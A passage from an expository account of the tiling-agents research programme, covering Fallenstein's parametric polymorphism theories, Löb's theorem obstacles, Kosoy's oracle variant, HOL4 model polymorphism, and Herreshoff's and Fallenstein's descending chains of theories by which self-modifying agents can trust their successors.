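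The name "parametric polymorphism" comes from programming, where it describes code that works unchanged on data of any type. The simplest example is the identity function, which returns its input. If every function must have one fixed type, the identity function on numbers cannot take itself as input, because it is not a number. A polymorphic identity function can, because the language treats the outer copy as a function on functions and the inner copy as a function on numbers. Fallenstein wanted a single theory that works the same way at every level of the hierarchy PA(0), PA(1), PA(2) and so on, with the theory at level n+1 justifying trust in the same theory at level n.

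Fallenstein went through three systems in August 2012 before finding one with a working proof.

### The first system, PA_K

In *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, Fallenstein added the symbol K to the language of PA. The new theory, PA_K, has the axiom "if PA(K) proves C, then C" for every formula C of the original language. The program AI_K works like AI(n), except that it searches the theorems of PA_K for "p is safe for K steps".

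Replacing K with a specific number turns a PA_K proof into a proof in one of the theories PA(n). If K is 6, for example, each added axiom becomes "if PA(6) proves C, then C", which is an axiom of PA(7). A PA_K proof of "p is safe for K steps" therefore becomes a PA(7) proof of "p is safe for 6 steps". The same substitution works for every number, so if all the PA(n) are sound, any program that AI_K accepts is safe for every number of steps. This part of the argument was correct and shows that AI_K is safe.

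The mistake was in the argument that AI_K accepts itself. PA_K has to prove that every program AI_K accepts is safe for K−1 steps, since the handover to that program uses up one step. Fallenstein argued roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that K > 0 and AI_K accepts p. Then PA_K proves "p is safe for K steps".
2. Substituting K−1 for K in that proof gives a proof in PA(K) that p is safe for K−1 steps.
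3. By the added axioms, p is safe for K−1 steps.

The commenter vi21maobk9vp asked whether the last step assumed the consistency of PA_K itself, which would invalidate the argument. While writing a reply, Fallenstein noticed another problem. The substitution in step 2 works with numerals. If K is 7, the resulting proof ends in "p is safe for 6 steps". But PA_K cannot determine the value of K, so it cannot replace K−1 with a numeral. Its axioms, as Fallenstein used them, each concern one sentence written out in full. There is an axiom for "p is safe for 5 steps" and another for "p is safe for 6 steps", but step 3 needs a single statement that covers whichever numeral K−1 equals.

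The conclusion is still true in Quirrell's game, and it follows from consistency by the argument already used for AI(6). Substituting ⊥ for C in the added axiom of PA_K gives the statement that PA(K) is consistent. So if p is not safe for K−1 steps, PA(K) cannot have proved that it is. AI_K therefore accepts itself. This repair depends on every failure in the game showing up in a finite chain. Fallenstein changed the axioms instead.

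### A theory that refers to itself

The second system doesn't mention the ladder. An early draft of *How to cheat Löb's Theorem* defined a theory, later called PPT.2, that adds an axiom to PA for every sentence C, including sentences that contain K:

If K > 0 and PPT.2 proves C, then C holds with K−1 in place of K.

The theory's axioms refer to the theory itself, which the diagonal lemma allows. Each use of an axiom lowers K by one, so the axiom now includes the change from K to K−1 that had caused the problem.

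Fallenstein soon noticed a gap in this version too. It has a separate axiom for each program p. Provided K > 0, this axiom leads from a PPT.2 proof of p's safety for K steps to the conclusion that p really is safe for one step fewer. However, the player cannot tell beforehand which programs its successor will accept, so it needs one theorem about all programs. The separate axioms are not enough to prove such a theorem, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of them.

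The third system, PPT.3, allows a free variable. For every formula F(x) with x as its only free variable, it has this axiom:

For every number x, if K > 0 and PPT.3 proves F(x), then F(x) holds with K−1 in place of K.

In the phrase "PPT.3 proves F(x)", x stands for the numeral of the number in question. For example, let F(x) be "x is less than K + 5". PPT.3 proves F(3), since 3 is less than K + 5 whatever K is. The axiom then implies that if K > 0, then 3 is less than (K−1) + 5. Programs have code numbers, so x can also range over programs.

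### Why every theorem is true for every K

PPT.3 is sound in the sense that, for every natural number n, all its theorems are true when K means n. Fallenstein proved this by induction on n.

Suppose first that K means 0. Then the condition K > 0 is false, so all the added axioms are true, regardless of what PPT.3 proves. The axioms of PA are also true, and deduction from true axioms gives only true theorems.

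Now suppose that all the theorems are true when K means n, and let K mean n+1. Take the added axiom for some formula F and some number m. If PPT.3 does not prove F(m), the axiom is true because its condition fails. If PPT.3 proves F(m), then F(m) is true when K means n, by assumption. The axiom's conclusion is F(m) with K−1 in place of K. Since K−1 now means n, this conclusion is true. All the axioms are therefore true when K means n+1, and so are all the theorems.

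The argument relies on the meaning of K having no effect on what PPT.3 proves. The phrase "PPT.3 proves F(m)" refers to the sentence F(m) by its code number. Any K in that sentence is a symbol in a string, and changing the value of K outside the quotation does not change the string. Fallenstein had confused the quoted and unquoted uses of K in the first proof, and introduced a separate notation for quoted expressions to distinguish them.

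The proof holds, but it cannot be carried out in PPT.3 because it uses the notion of truth for all sentences of arithmetic, which no formula of arithmetic can express. One has to accept the usual picture of the natural numbers from outside the theory, much as one has to accept the soundness of the PA(n) to argue that AI_Q2 is safe.

### How the player approves itself

Let AI_PPT be the program that searches the first 3^^^3 theorems of PPT.3 for "p is safe for K steps". It doubles down on p if it finds that theorem and takes its winnings otherwise. If AI_PPT doubles down on p, soundness implies that p is safe for n steps for every n, so p is safe. Since AI_PPT also never self-destructs, it is safe itself.

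PPT.3 has a short proof that AI_PPT is safe for K steps:

1. For every p, if AI_PPT accepts p, then PPT.3 proves "p is safe for K steps". This follows from reading the code.
2. For every p, if K > 0 and PPT.3 proves "p is safe for K steps", then p is safe for K−1 steps. This is the added axiom with "x is safe for K steps" for F(x).
3. So if K > 0, every program that AI_PPT accepts is safe for K−1 steps.
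4. AI_PPT contains no instruction to self-destruct. A program that never self-destructs and accepts only programs that are safe for K−1 steps is safe for K steps. So if K > 0, AI_PPT is safe for K steps.
5. If K = 0, AI_PPT is safe for K steps because there are no steps to check.

AI_PPT finds this proof well within its limit and doubles down on a copy of itself. It also accepts a version that searches 4^^^^4 theorems, because the proof does not depend on the length of the search. The second step replaces the one that AI(7) could not take. From a proof that p is safe for some number of steps, AI_PPT only has to infer that p is safe for one step fewer.

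The smallest values of K show how the pieces fit together:

| Value of K | What the added axioms provide | What "AI_PPT is safe for K steps" requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | nothing |
| 1 | theorems hold with K = 0 | AI_PPT never self-destructs |
| 2 | theorems hold with K = 1 | AI_PPT never self-destructs and never accepts a program that can self-destruct in its first round |

For K = 1, reading the code is enough. The added axioms would only show that any program AI_PPT accepts is safe for zero steps, which is true of every program.

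For K = 2, suppose Quirrell shows AI_PPT the program B, which always self-destructs. AI_PPT would accept B only if PPT.3 proved "B is safe for K steps". That theorem would have to be true for K = 1, but B is not safe for even one step, so PPT.3 does not prove it. The added axiom lets PPT.3 apply this reasoning to all programs at once. With K = 3, the same axiom rules out any program that can self-destruct in its first round or accept another program that self-destructs in the next round.

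### Why Löb's theorem does not apply

The new axioms look inconsistent at first, because replacing K with K−1 doesn't change a sentence without K, such as 0 = 1. A commenter asked why PPT.2 doesn't therefore contain "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" and so prove 0 = 1 by Löb's theorem. The commenter said that Marcello, presumably Marcello Herreshoff, had noticed this while reading the earlier attempt.

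The axiom also has the condition K > 0, which PPT.3 never proves, because all its theorems are true when K means 0 and K > 0 is false in that case. In the twelve-line proof of Löb's theorem, with □ for provability in PPT.3 and a sentence C that doesn't contain K, lines 1 to 7 still work. Line 8 was □C → C, but PPT.3 has only "if K > 0, then □C → C". This condition carries over to line 10, which becomes "if K > 0, then S". To reach □S on line 11, PPT.3 would need a proof of S without the condition, so the derivation stops there.

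Another commenter suggested removing the condition by choosing a value for K. With 15 in place of K, the axioms for sentences without K reduce to "if PPT.2 proves C, then C". This still causes no contradiction, because the substitution creates a new theory whose axioms are about provability in PPT.2, not provability in the new theory. The new theory can prove PPT.2 consistent without running into Löb's theorem, just as PA(1) can prove PA consistent.

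Someone else wondered whether one could raise K by one before applying the axiom, so that the two changes cancel. This would work if PPT.3 could always replace K with K+1 in a theorem, but it has no such rule. K is a constant that occurs in its axioms, and a theorem that is true for every value of K may not be provable with K+1 in place of K. If PPT.3 did have the rule, an added axiom would become "if K+1 > 0 and PPT.3 proves F(x), then F(x)". Since K+1 is always greater than 0, this would give the full soundness schema, and the theory would be inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

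The player can therefore approve of itself only if it does not know K. Suppose a theory proved K > 1 and also proved the general claim in step 2, that every program it proves safe for K steps is safe for K−1 steps. B is not safe for even one step, so the theory would prove that it does not prove "B is safe for K steps". An inconsistent theory proves everything, so the theory would have proved its own consistency and, by Gödel's theorem, would be inconsistent.

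This rules out a strengthening that Fallenstein had considered in the first post, which was to add the axioms K > 1, K > 2, K > 3 and so on to PA_K so that the theory could prove everything that any PA(n) can prove. The stronger theory is consistent, because a finite proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and a large enough K satisfies all of those. In the comments, vi21maobk9vp pointed out that PA_K proves "K = 0 or PA_K is consistent" and worried about adding K > 10. Fallenstein replied that the stronger theory cannot prove the same about itself, because a proof in it corresponds to proofs in PA(n) only for sufficiently large n, and it cannot prove that K is large enough. Fallenstein left open whether a player could still use the stronger theory, but the argument about B shows that such a player cannot approve itself through the general claim in step 2.

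### What the player cannot conclude

Someone who accepts the soundness proof can infer that any program AI_PPT accepts is safe forever. AI_PPT can't infer this itself, because K is one particular number about which its theory proves almost nothing. K might even be 0, which would make "safe for K steps" an empty claim. AI_PPT therefore accepts its successor without a general proof that the successor will be safe for 100 steps, or even for two.

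The ladder partly remains. Replacing K with a fixed number n turns every theorem of PPT.3 into a theorem of PA(n). If K is 7, the first player reasons with at most the strength of PA(7), and its trust in the second player depends on theorems being true when K is 6, where PA(6) is strong enough. The third player corresponds to level 5, and so on. Unlike the AI(n), these programs don't have their levels written into their code. They all use PPT.3, and the same proof works for each handover, so the line never has to end.

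This also limits the ordinary arithmetic that the player can prove. If PPT.3 proves a sentence C that doesn't contain K, we can replace K with 0 throughout the proof. Each added axiom then has the false condition 0 > 0, so PA can prove the axiom, and the result is a PA proof of C. PPT.3 therefore proves the same sentences without K as PA does. Fallenstein made this claim for PPT.2 in a comment, on the condition that the soundness proof was right. PA_K is slightly stronger. Replacing K with 0 turns its proofs into PA(1) proofs, and it proves the same sentences without K as PA(1) does.

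In the game, AI_PPT can do more than this comparison suggests. The program D self-destructs if it finds a contradiction in PA. PPT.3 cannot prove that PA is consistent, but it proves that PA is consistent if K > 0. If K = 0, D is safe for K steps anyway. So PPT.3 proves "D is safe for K steps", and AI_PPT accepts D, which AI(0) rejects.

Let D₁ be the same program with PA(1) in place of PA. AI_PPT rejects D₁ because, to prove that D₁ is safe for K steps, PPT.3 would have to prove that PA(1) is consistent even when K = 1, and PA(1) cannot prove this. Now let E be a program that doubles down on D₁ and takes its winnings on everything else. E itself never self-destructs, so D₁ matters only if K is at least 2, and in that case PPT.3 can prove that PA(1) is consistent. AI_PPT therefore accepts E, even though E would go on to accept D₁. The player thus uses stronger mathematics for dangers further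 in the future, although D₁ is equally safe in either round.

PPT.3 also fails the test of reflectively coherent quantified belief. It proves that, for every n, it can prove "n does not code a contradiction in PPT.3". From this it can conclude only that if K > 0, no number codes such a contradiction. Similarly, it can't prove Goodstein's theorem unconditionally, only that if K > 0, every Goodstein sequence reaches 0.

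Naturalistic trust is similarly incomplete. Suppose a machine in the next room also uses PPT.3 and displays a lemma L that doesn't contain K. The agent could use L directly if one of its own subroutines had proved it, but from the machine's proof it can infer only "if K > 0, then L". This may be enough for a goal such as "no harm for K steps", since the case K = 0 is trivial. But if the machine displays "opening the valve is safe for K steps", the agent can infer only that opening the valve is safe for K−1 steps, which does not satisfy its own rule. In Quirrell's game, the lost step corresponds to the round in which control passes to the successor. Reading a display involves no such round, so nothing makes up for the loss. Fallenstein had already remarked that the first proof was tied more closely to the rounds of the game than seemed elegant.

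### Comparison with the quining approach

After the second post, Wei Dai asked Fallenstein by email for a problem that parametric polymorphism could solve but quining could not. Fallenstein had no answer and suspected that a version of AI_Q2 using plain PA might be equivalent to a proposal by a commenter called Giles.

Giles had suggested calling a program quasi-safe if it does not self-destruct at time 0, PA proves that it does not self-destruct at time 1, PA proves that PA proves that it does not self-destruct at time 2, and so on, though Giles warned that the numbering might be off by one. Someone who believes that PA is sound can remove the layers of "PA proves" one at a time and conclude that a quasi-safe program never self-destructs. Giles thought that a program that accepts whatever it can prove quasi-safe would itself be quasi-safe, but did not prove this in the comment. Fallenstein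 thought that Giles's version looked like another instance of parametric polymorphism, and that if the two proposals were equivalent, Giles's made it clearer what was going on. The number of layers corresponds to K and grows by one with each step into the future.

The approaches differ slightly in how they treat the program D. AI_PPT accepts D, but a version of AI_Q2 that uses PA rejects it, because proving that D never self-destructs would require proving that PA is consistent. This hardly settles Wei Dai's question, since AI_Q2 accepts D if it uses PA(1). The approaches differ more in what the agent has to prove. AI_Q2 compares its successor's choices with those of its own family, while AI_PPT proves that no chain of at most K programs ends in self-destruction. The second condition is about what will happen, and an agent can use a condition of this kind to judge actions other than rewrites.

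### An oracle in place of a time limit

In their 2013 paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff adopted the repaired theory under the name T_κ, with κ (kappa) in place of K and a base theory T that need not be PA. Researchers informally called κ "the number of ineffable mystery". An agent based on T_κ may take an action if it proves that the action will have no bad consequences for κ steps. Because the agent cannot prove any upper limit on κ, the action must in effect be safe indefinitely.

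A time limit of κ steps suits a goal such as avoiding disaster better than it suits expected utility. If utility depends only on the first κ steps and κ could be any number, an agent can prove little about how much utility it will get. Vanessa Kosoy ran into this problem in 2014 while adapting T_κ to a measure of machine intelligence based on updateless decision theory. Kosoy stopped using κ as a time limit and instead gave the agent an oracle, a source of answers outside its own program. The agent can ask the oracle whether κ is greater than any given n, and the oracle always answers yes.

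In Kosoy's model, each agent outputs an action and the program of the next agent. The first agent may make a move if, for some n, T_κ proves that the move achieves the goal provided κ > n. The oracle has confirmed the condition, so the agent may use κ > 0, which T_κ cannot prove.

The successor follows the same rule, except that it treats the oracle's answers as being about κ+1 and replaces κ with κ+1 in the goal. Suppose the oracle confirms κ > n and the successor acts on a proof in T_κ of this sentence: "if κ+1 > n and the successor makes this move, then the goal, with κ+1 for κ, is achieved." The parent knows that the successor will act only on such a proof. Using κ > 0, the parent applies the soundness axiom, which replaces κ with κ−1, so every κ+1 in the sentence becomes κ. The parent can then conclude that if κ > n and the successor makes the move, the parent's own goal is achieved.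 The successor's use of κ+1 offsets the reduction by one that normally comes with trusting a successor's proof.

Kosoy illustrated this with a goal about numbers. Starting from agent 0, each agent m should output m²+1, giving the sequence 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on. The goal also counts as achieved if the first agent to depart from this sequence outputs 0, which is what an agent does when it finds no suitable proof. Agent 0 outputs 1 and considers a successor that follows the modified rule. If the successor outputs 0, the goal is achieved by definition. If it outputs anything else, it has a proof that its move achieves the goal, and agent 0 can trust that proof by the argument above.

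The oracle's answers cannot all be true, since no natural number is greater than every n. Any finite set of them is consistent with T_κ, so they never cause a contradiction for the agent, but its belief that κ is an ordinary number conflicts with how the oracle behaves. A commenter suspected that the agents could also put off a task forever, each trusting the next to do it. Kosoy agreed, and restricted the guarantee to goals whose failure always becomes certain at some finite time.

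The agent in this model also believes that the line of successors of its own kind will effectively end after κ steps. To remove this limit, Kosoy tried replacing the natural numbers with ordinals, so that an agent could prove that the line would continue without end. Kosoy later found an error in this transfinite version and noted it in the post.

### Model polymorphism in a proof assistant

Fallenstein later worked with Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, on a version of the trick that runs on a computer. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) uses HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), which is a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks every step. Higher-order logic can express statements about functions and collections as well as numbers, and it is much stronger than PA.

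Fallenstein and Kumar first built a tool for reasoning from "φ is provable" to φ. It uses two copies of the logic. Outer HOL is the logic in which the user proves theorems, and inner HOL is the same logic described as data inside outer HOL, as code numbers describe PA inside PA. Kumar and others had already proved a soundness theorem in HOL4, which says that every sentence provable in inner HOL is true in all models of inner HOL. A model is a structure that gives the symbols a meaning and makes the axioms true. To get from this theorem to φ itself, Fallenstein and Kumar needed a model in which φ means the same as it does in outer HOL.

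HOL cannot prove that such a model exists, because it would then prove its own consistency. They therefore assume that outer HOL has a type large enough to hold a suitable universe of sets. They connect this assumption to a standard one in set theory, that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Such a cardinal is an infinite size so large that the sets built below it satisfy all the usual axioms.

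The tool also has to show that each sentence keeps its meaning in the model. Given the expression "the number after x", for example, it proves that the value of the inner version in the model corresponds to the value of the outer expression. It works up from the smallest parts of an expression, then builds a model that satisfies nearly all the assumptions this requires. It does not cover expressions that depend on the type containing the universe of sets. It also excludes axioms that users add, since these could be false.

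Assuming one large cardinal lets outer HOL justify what inner HOL proves, but inner HOL cannot use the same assumption to justify a further copy of the logic inside it. Similarly, AI(1) can trust AI(0) but not a program of its own strength. To allow repeated trust, Fallenstein and Kumar assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and extend the tool to what they call model polymorphism. It is meant for verifying that a system always keeps some safety property even if it can replace itself, including the part that does the replacing. The infinite hierarchy is a far stronger assumption than PPT.3 needs, since the soundness proof for PPT.3 relies only on the natural numbers.

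Fallenstein and Kumar implemented all of this in HOL4 and published the code. HOL4 checked the general machinery for trusting proofs repeatedly. According to MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), the next goal was to build toy agents in HOL, and Fallenstein and Kumar had a grant from the Future of Life Institute to continue.

The announcement also reports implementation difficulties that the earlier theory had not made obvious. The most important came from HOL's own polymorphism. A polymorphic constant in HOL has a different instance for each type, and the tool has to match each instance the user's expression needs with the right object in the model. Fallenstein and Kumar had to label the objects by type to prevent mismatches. Fallenstein took these difficulties as a warning that researchers who work only on the mathematics could have a poor sense of where the engineering problems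 lie.

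## An endless chain of theories, each trusting the next

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper describes a second workaround, in which each agent uses a different theory that trusts only the next agent's theory. Here, one theory trusts another if it contains the other's soundness schema.

In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) encountered both sides of the problem that the chain of theories is meant to solve. They first gave their agents an axiom for trusting future versions that use the same proof system. The axiom seemed reasonable but was too strong, for reasons related to Gödel's theorems. When they based the agents on ZFC without the axiom, their proof failed.

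The sequence PA(0), PA(1), PA(2), ... lies between these extremes, since each theory trusts the one below it and none trusts itself. The chain of trust ends at PA(0) because each step lowers the index. If theory n trusted theory n+1 instead, the chain would never end.

### The naive chain

For each n, let N(n) be PA plus the soundness schema for N(n+1). An agent using N(0) could then approve a successor using N(1), which could approve one using N(2), and so on. But all these theories are inconsistent, by an argument that shifts proofs along the chain:

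1. Take any proof in N(0) and raise the number of every theory it mentions by one. An axiom about trusting N(1) becomes an axiom about trusting N(2), which N(1) has. The result is a proof in N(1).
2. N(0) can establish this general fact. It therefore proves that if N(0) proves 0 = 1, so does N(1). (The sentence 0 = 1 mentions no theory, so the renumbering leaves it alone.)
3. N(0) trusts N(1), so it proves that N(1) does not prove 0 = 1.
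4. N(0) therefore proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent.

The first step may fail because arithmetic has no symbol for N(1), only a long formula about code numbers. A proof might depend on an incidental property of those numbers, such as whether the code of a certain axiom is even, and then it might not be valid after the renumbering.

It is not obvious that the chain exists, because the definition of N(0) refers to N(1), whose definition refers to N(2), and so on without end. *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* (Stiennon, 2013) presents a theorem by Will Sawin and Fallenstein showing that it does. The diagonal lemma provides a chain of theories that fits the definition, and in any two chains that fit it, the theories at each number prove the same theorems.

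The proof of the theorem's second half uses Löb's theorem. Let U and V be two lists that fit the definition, and suppose PA proves that they match. Every U(n) and V(n) contains PA, so each proves this too. Within these theories, trusting U(n+1) is then equivalent to trusting V(n+1), so U(n) and V(n) have equivalent axioms and the lists do match. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves that the lists match, then they match". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that they match.

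Any two lists of theories that fit the definition must match, which makes the shift rigorous. Removing N(0) from the chain and renumbering the rest from zero gives a list that fits the same definition, since each theory still trusts the next. The new list therefore matches the old one, and N(0) proves the same theorems as N(1). This means N(0) trusts a theory equivalent to itself, which Löb's theorem rules out for a consistent theory. Stiennon gives a shorter proof. A list in which every theory is just a contradiction also fits the definition, because any theory that trusts an inconsistent theory is itself inconsistent. The naive chain must match this list, so every theory in it is inconsistent.

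### Herreshoff's condition

Herreshoff repaired the chain by making each act of trust conditional. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is standard set theory without the axiom of choice. The theory H(n) is PA plus this axiom for every formula F(x):

If ψ(n), then for every x, if H(n+1) proves F(x), then F(x).

From here on, we assume that ZF is consistent, so every ψ(n) is true. PA can prove any single one by decoding n and checking that it is not such a proof. H(7) proves ψ(7) this way, so it has the whole soundness schema for H(8). In Quirrell's game, a player that uses H(7) can accept one that uses H(8) by the same four-step argument that AI(7) uses to accept AI(6).

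PA cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for every n. If it could, it would prove that ZF is consistent, and since ZF proves everything PA does, ZF would prove its own consistency. This stops the shift, in which we remove H(0) and renumber the remaining theories. The theory now at position n depends on ψ(n+1) instead of ψ(n), so the shortened chain fits a different definition. PA cannot prove the two conditions equivalent for every n either, because it could then start from ψ(0) and prove ψ(n) for every n by induction.

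The condition has to concern a theory stronger than PA. Suppose we used "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in PA". PA proves that it can prove every instance of this, since if some n did code such a contradiction, PA would prove everything. PA could then show that every theory in the chain can establish its own condition, so the chain would again fit the naive definition and collapse. The corresponding argument fails for ZF because, if some n coded a contradiction in ZF, PA might well still be consistent, and it would prove that ψ(n) is false.

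### Looking for the first false line

The consistency proof for H(0) works in PA⁺, which is PA with an added truth predicate for sentences of arithmetic. PA⁺ has axioms for how the predicate behaves and allows induction on formulas that contain it. ZF can define truth for these sentences, so it proves every sentence of arithmetic that PA⁺ proves.

The argument inside PA⁺ runs as follows:

1. Suppose H(0) is inconsistent. Then there is an H(0) proof of 0 = 1. Its last line is false, so it has a first false line.
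2. That line cannot be an axiom of PA, because those are true. It cannot follow from earlier lines either, because they are true and deduction preserves truth. It must therefore be one of the axioms about trusting H(1).
3. Such an axiom is false only if ψ(0) is true and H(1) proves some false sentence.
4. The H(1) proof of that sentence also has a first false line. By the same reasoning, ψ(1) is true and H(2) proves a false sentence, and so on. By induction, ψ(n) is true for every n.

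PA⁺ therefore proves that if H(0) is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent. Suppose H(0) were inconsistent. PA⁺ would prove this, because the contradiction can be checked line by line, and so PA⁺ would prove that ZF is consistent. ZF would then also prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem would make it inconsistent. So H(0) is consistent as long as ZF is. The later theories are then consistent too, because H(n) trusts H(n+1) and would inherit any contradiction in it.

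Suppose 3 were the smallest number coding a contradiction in ZF. (The code of a real proof would be vastly larger.) PA would then prove that ψ(3) is false, so the added axioms of H(3) would have no effect.

| Theory | Condition | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| H(3) | ψ(3) is false | PA |
| H(2) | ψ(2) is true | PA plus the soundness schema for PA, which is PA(1) |
| H(1) | ψ(1) is true | PA(2) |
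| H(0) | ψ(0) is true | PA(3) |

The search for a false line would end at H(3), because PA proves nothing false. The chain would be the finite ladder with the numbers reversed, and an agent starting at H(0) could make three handovers before reaching an agent that trusts no successor.

The axioms of H(0) are the same string of symbols whether or not ZF is consistent. An agent using H(0) can check ψ(0), ψ(1) and as many more cases as it has time for, but a later case could still fail. It cannot use its theory to determine whether the chain is endless or stops somewhere beyond the cases it has checked.

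### Why every agent expects the line to end

H(0) does take a view on which kind of chain it belongs to, and the view is wrong. Let Z be the sentence "ZF is inconsistent", which is the same as "ψ(n) is false for some n". Löb's theorem implies that every theory in Herreshoff's chain proves Z:

1. Suppose PA proves that every H(n) proves Z.
2. Each H(n) contains PA, so it proves that H(n+1) proves Z.
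3. H(n) also proves that Z follows in either of two cases. If ψ(n) is false, Z is true by definition. If ψ(n) is true, the trust axiom applies, and Z is true because H(n+1) proves it.
4. So every H(n) proves Z.

PA can carry out these steps, so by Löb's theorem it proves that every H(n) proves Z. Since PA is sound, every H(n) does prove Z.

An agent using H(0) thus concludes that some number codes a contradiction in ZF, and that its line of successors will reach a theory that does not trust the next one. It can never find where this happens, because for any number it checks, it can prove that the failure is not there. An agent using H(1,000,000) has checked a million more cases and is just as sure that the failure is still ahead.

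H(0) is therefore consistent but unsound. To contradict itself, it would have to prove ψ(n) false for a particular number n. It has only nonstandard models, meaning that any structure that satisfies its axioms must contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. One of these extra numbers codes the supposed contradiction in ZF. If ZF were inconsistent, H(0) would be sound, because it would then be equivalent to one of the theories PA(n).

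In Quirrell's game the false belief does no harm, because a consistent theory cannot prove an unsafe program safe. But it can do harm when a goal requires something to happen eventually. Suppose an agent's goal is for a valve to open at some time, and it considers a program that searches through the proofs of ZF and opens the valve if it finds a contradiction. H(0) proves that the program will open the valve, so the agent may run it, and the valve never opens.

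The chain is unsound, but the trust it provides is strong. H(n) trusts a theory that contains PA, so it proves Goodstein's theorem as PA(1) does. It also contains PA(1), PA(2) and every other finite level of that hierarchy, because it can check as many of the later conditions as each level requires. A line of agents using these theories never falls below that strength, so it passes the test of indefinitely tiling trust.

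### Weaver's challenge

The chain also gives one answer to a challenge that the mathematician Nik Weaver raised in 2005 against formal accounts of what a reasoner should accept. Suppose a reasoner can see that it would accept φ(n) for each number n. Weaver asked what could then justify its refusal to accept φ(n) for all n at once. Under Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's requirement of reflectively coherent quantified belief, an agent must not have this gap.

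Herreshoff's chain depends on a sentence ψ(n) that each theory can prove case by case but must not prove in general. This is coherent given what H(0) proves about itself, though it seems at first to be an easy target for criticism. H(0) does not prove that it can prove every case. It proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, and that checking that number would reveal the failure.

This works for ψ but not in every case. H(0) proves that, for every n, it can prove "n does not code a contradiction in H(0)", by the same argument as for PA(7). It cannot prove that no n codes such a contradiction, so Weaver's question still applies there. Even for ψ, the coherence depends on a false claim about ZF. A human mathematician who declined to assert that ZF is consistent would be unlikely to justify that decision by asserting that ZF is inconsistent.

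### Proving the next theory consistent

A workshop in December 2013 took up the problem of unsoundness. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists the resulting notes, including Stiennon's, Nate Soares's *Fallenstein's Monster*, and Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (2013). The last note credits the work to Paul Christiano and Fallenstein, building on earlier work by Herreshoff and others.

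The new chain keeps the condition and asks for less trust. Let S(n) be PA plus a single axiom:

If ψ(n), then S(n+1) is consistent.

Here ψ(n) refers to ZFC instead of ZF, which makes no difference because ZFC is consistent exactly when ZF is. S(n) proves ψ(n) by checking n, and therefore proves that S(n+1) is consistent. The condition is still necessary because without it, a list of inconsistent theories would fit the definition, and by the uniqueness theorem no other kind of list would.

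To prove S(0) consistent, we first argue inside ZFC. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the first number for which ψ(n) is false. PA can prove that ψ(n) is false, so the axiom of S(n) adds nothing and S(n) is equivalent to PA. S(n−1) is then equivalent to PA plus "PA is consistent", S(n−2) is equivalent to S(n−1) plus "S(n−1) is consistent", and so on down to S(0). ZFC proves that all of these theories are consistent, so it proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, S(0) is consistent, or equivalently that if S(0) is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.

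The rest of the proof is the same as for Herreshoff's chain. If S(0) were inconsistent, ZFC could verify the contradiction and would then prove its own consistency, which would make ZFC inconsistent. If some S(n+1) were inconsistent, S(n) could verify that, contradicting its theorem that S(n+1) is consistent. S(n) would then be inconsistent as well, and so would every earlier theory back to S(0).

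It follows that S(n) is sound, because the only axiom it adds to PA is that S(n+1) is consistent if ψ(n) holds, and we have just shown that S(n+1) is consistent. In Herreshoff's chain, the corresponding axioms express the soundness of the next theory, which a proof of consistency does not establish.

The false theorem Z does not reappear. Suppose S(n) proves that S(n+1) proves "ZFC is inconsistent". Herreshoff's theories could then conclude that ZFC is inconsistent, because they trust whatever the next theory proves. But S(n) assumes only that S(n+1) is consistent, and a consistent theory can prove false things, so the argument stops at its third step.

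Fallenstein also gives a version that does not use set theory. The condition becomes "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in S(0)", so the chain refers back to its first member. If S(0) were inconsistent, it would be equivalent to one of the theories we get from PA by adding a statement of consistency finitely many times. Anyone who accepts that those theories are all consistent can therefore accept the whole chain, without any opinion about ZFC.

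### What consistency is enough for

The argument that let AI(7) trust AI(6) relied only on consistency. It works for any sentence stating that every number passes some mechanical check, because if a number failed, S(n+1) could verify the failure. Logicians call these Π₁ sentences, and each S(n) can trust S(n+1) on all of them.

The same holds for an agent with the goal "do not destroy the world", provided a bounded calculation can determine, for each time t, whether the world has been destroyed before t. If S(n+1) proves that an action achieves this goal, S(n) can conclude that it does. S(n) cannot do this for "the valve will open at some time". However long the valve has stayed shut, it could still open later, so S(n+1) could be consistent and still prove the claim when it is false, and S(n) has no general way to rule that out.

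Assuming that ZFC is consistent, the three chains compare as follows:

| Chain | What each theory proves about the next | Consistent | Sound | Proves Goodstein's theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, N(n) | it is sound | no | no | yes, along with everything else |
| Herreshoff's, H(n) | it is sound | yes | no | yes |
| Fallenstein's, S(n) | it is consistent | yes | yes | no |

The last entry holds because S(n) adds only one true Π₁ sentence to PA, and, as noted earlier, adding such sentences is never enough to prove Goodstein's theorem. An agent using S(0) cannot lose the theorem, because it starts without it.

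Each theory in the endless chain is weaker than the one before it. For example, S(0) proves everything that S(1) proves, and also that S(1) is consistent, which S(1) cannot prove. In the game, a player using S(0) could accept a program that self-destructs on finding a contradiction in S(1), but its successor, using S(1), would have to reject the same program.

Such a chain seems to conflict with the fact that any decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite. Logicians measure a theory's strength by its proof-theoretic ordinal, which roughly reflects the longest processes the theory can prove will end. The ordinal of S(n) never rises as n grows and can fall only finitely often, so Fallenstein concluded that it is constant from some point on. From then on, an agent can have arbitrarily many successors that are equally strong by this measure, though each proves slightly less than the one before.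 Fallenstein conjectured that all the S(n) have the same ordinal as PA but had not had time to check.

An agent using S(0) cannot approve a successor that also uses S(0), but it can approve one that uses S(1). The chain is therefore useful even though S(0) already contains every later theory. If S(0) being stronger were a reason to reject the later theories, we would have to reject every sound theory, since adding a statement of its consistency always gives a stronger one.

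### Whether a chain could have both

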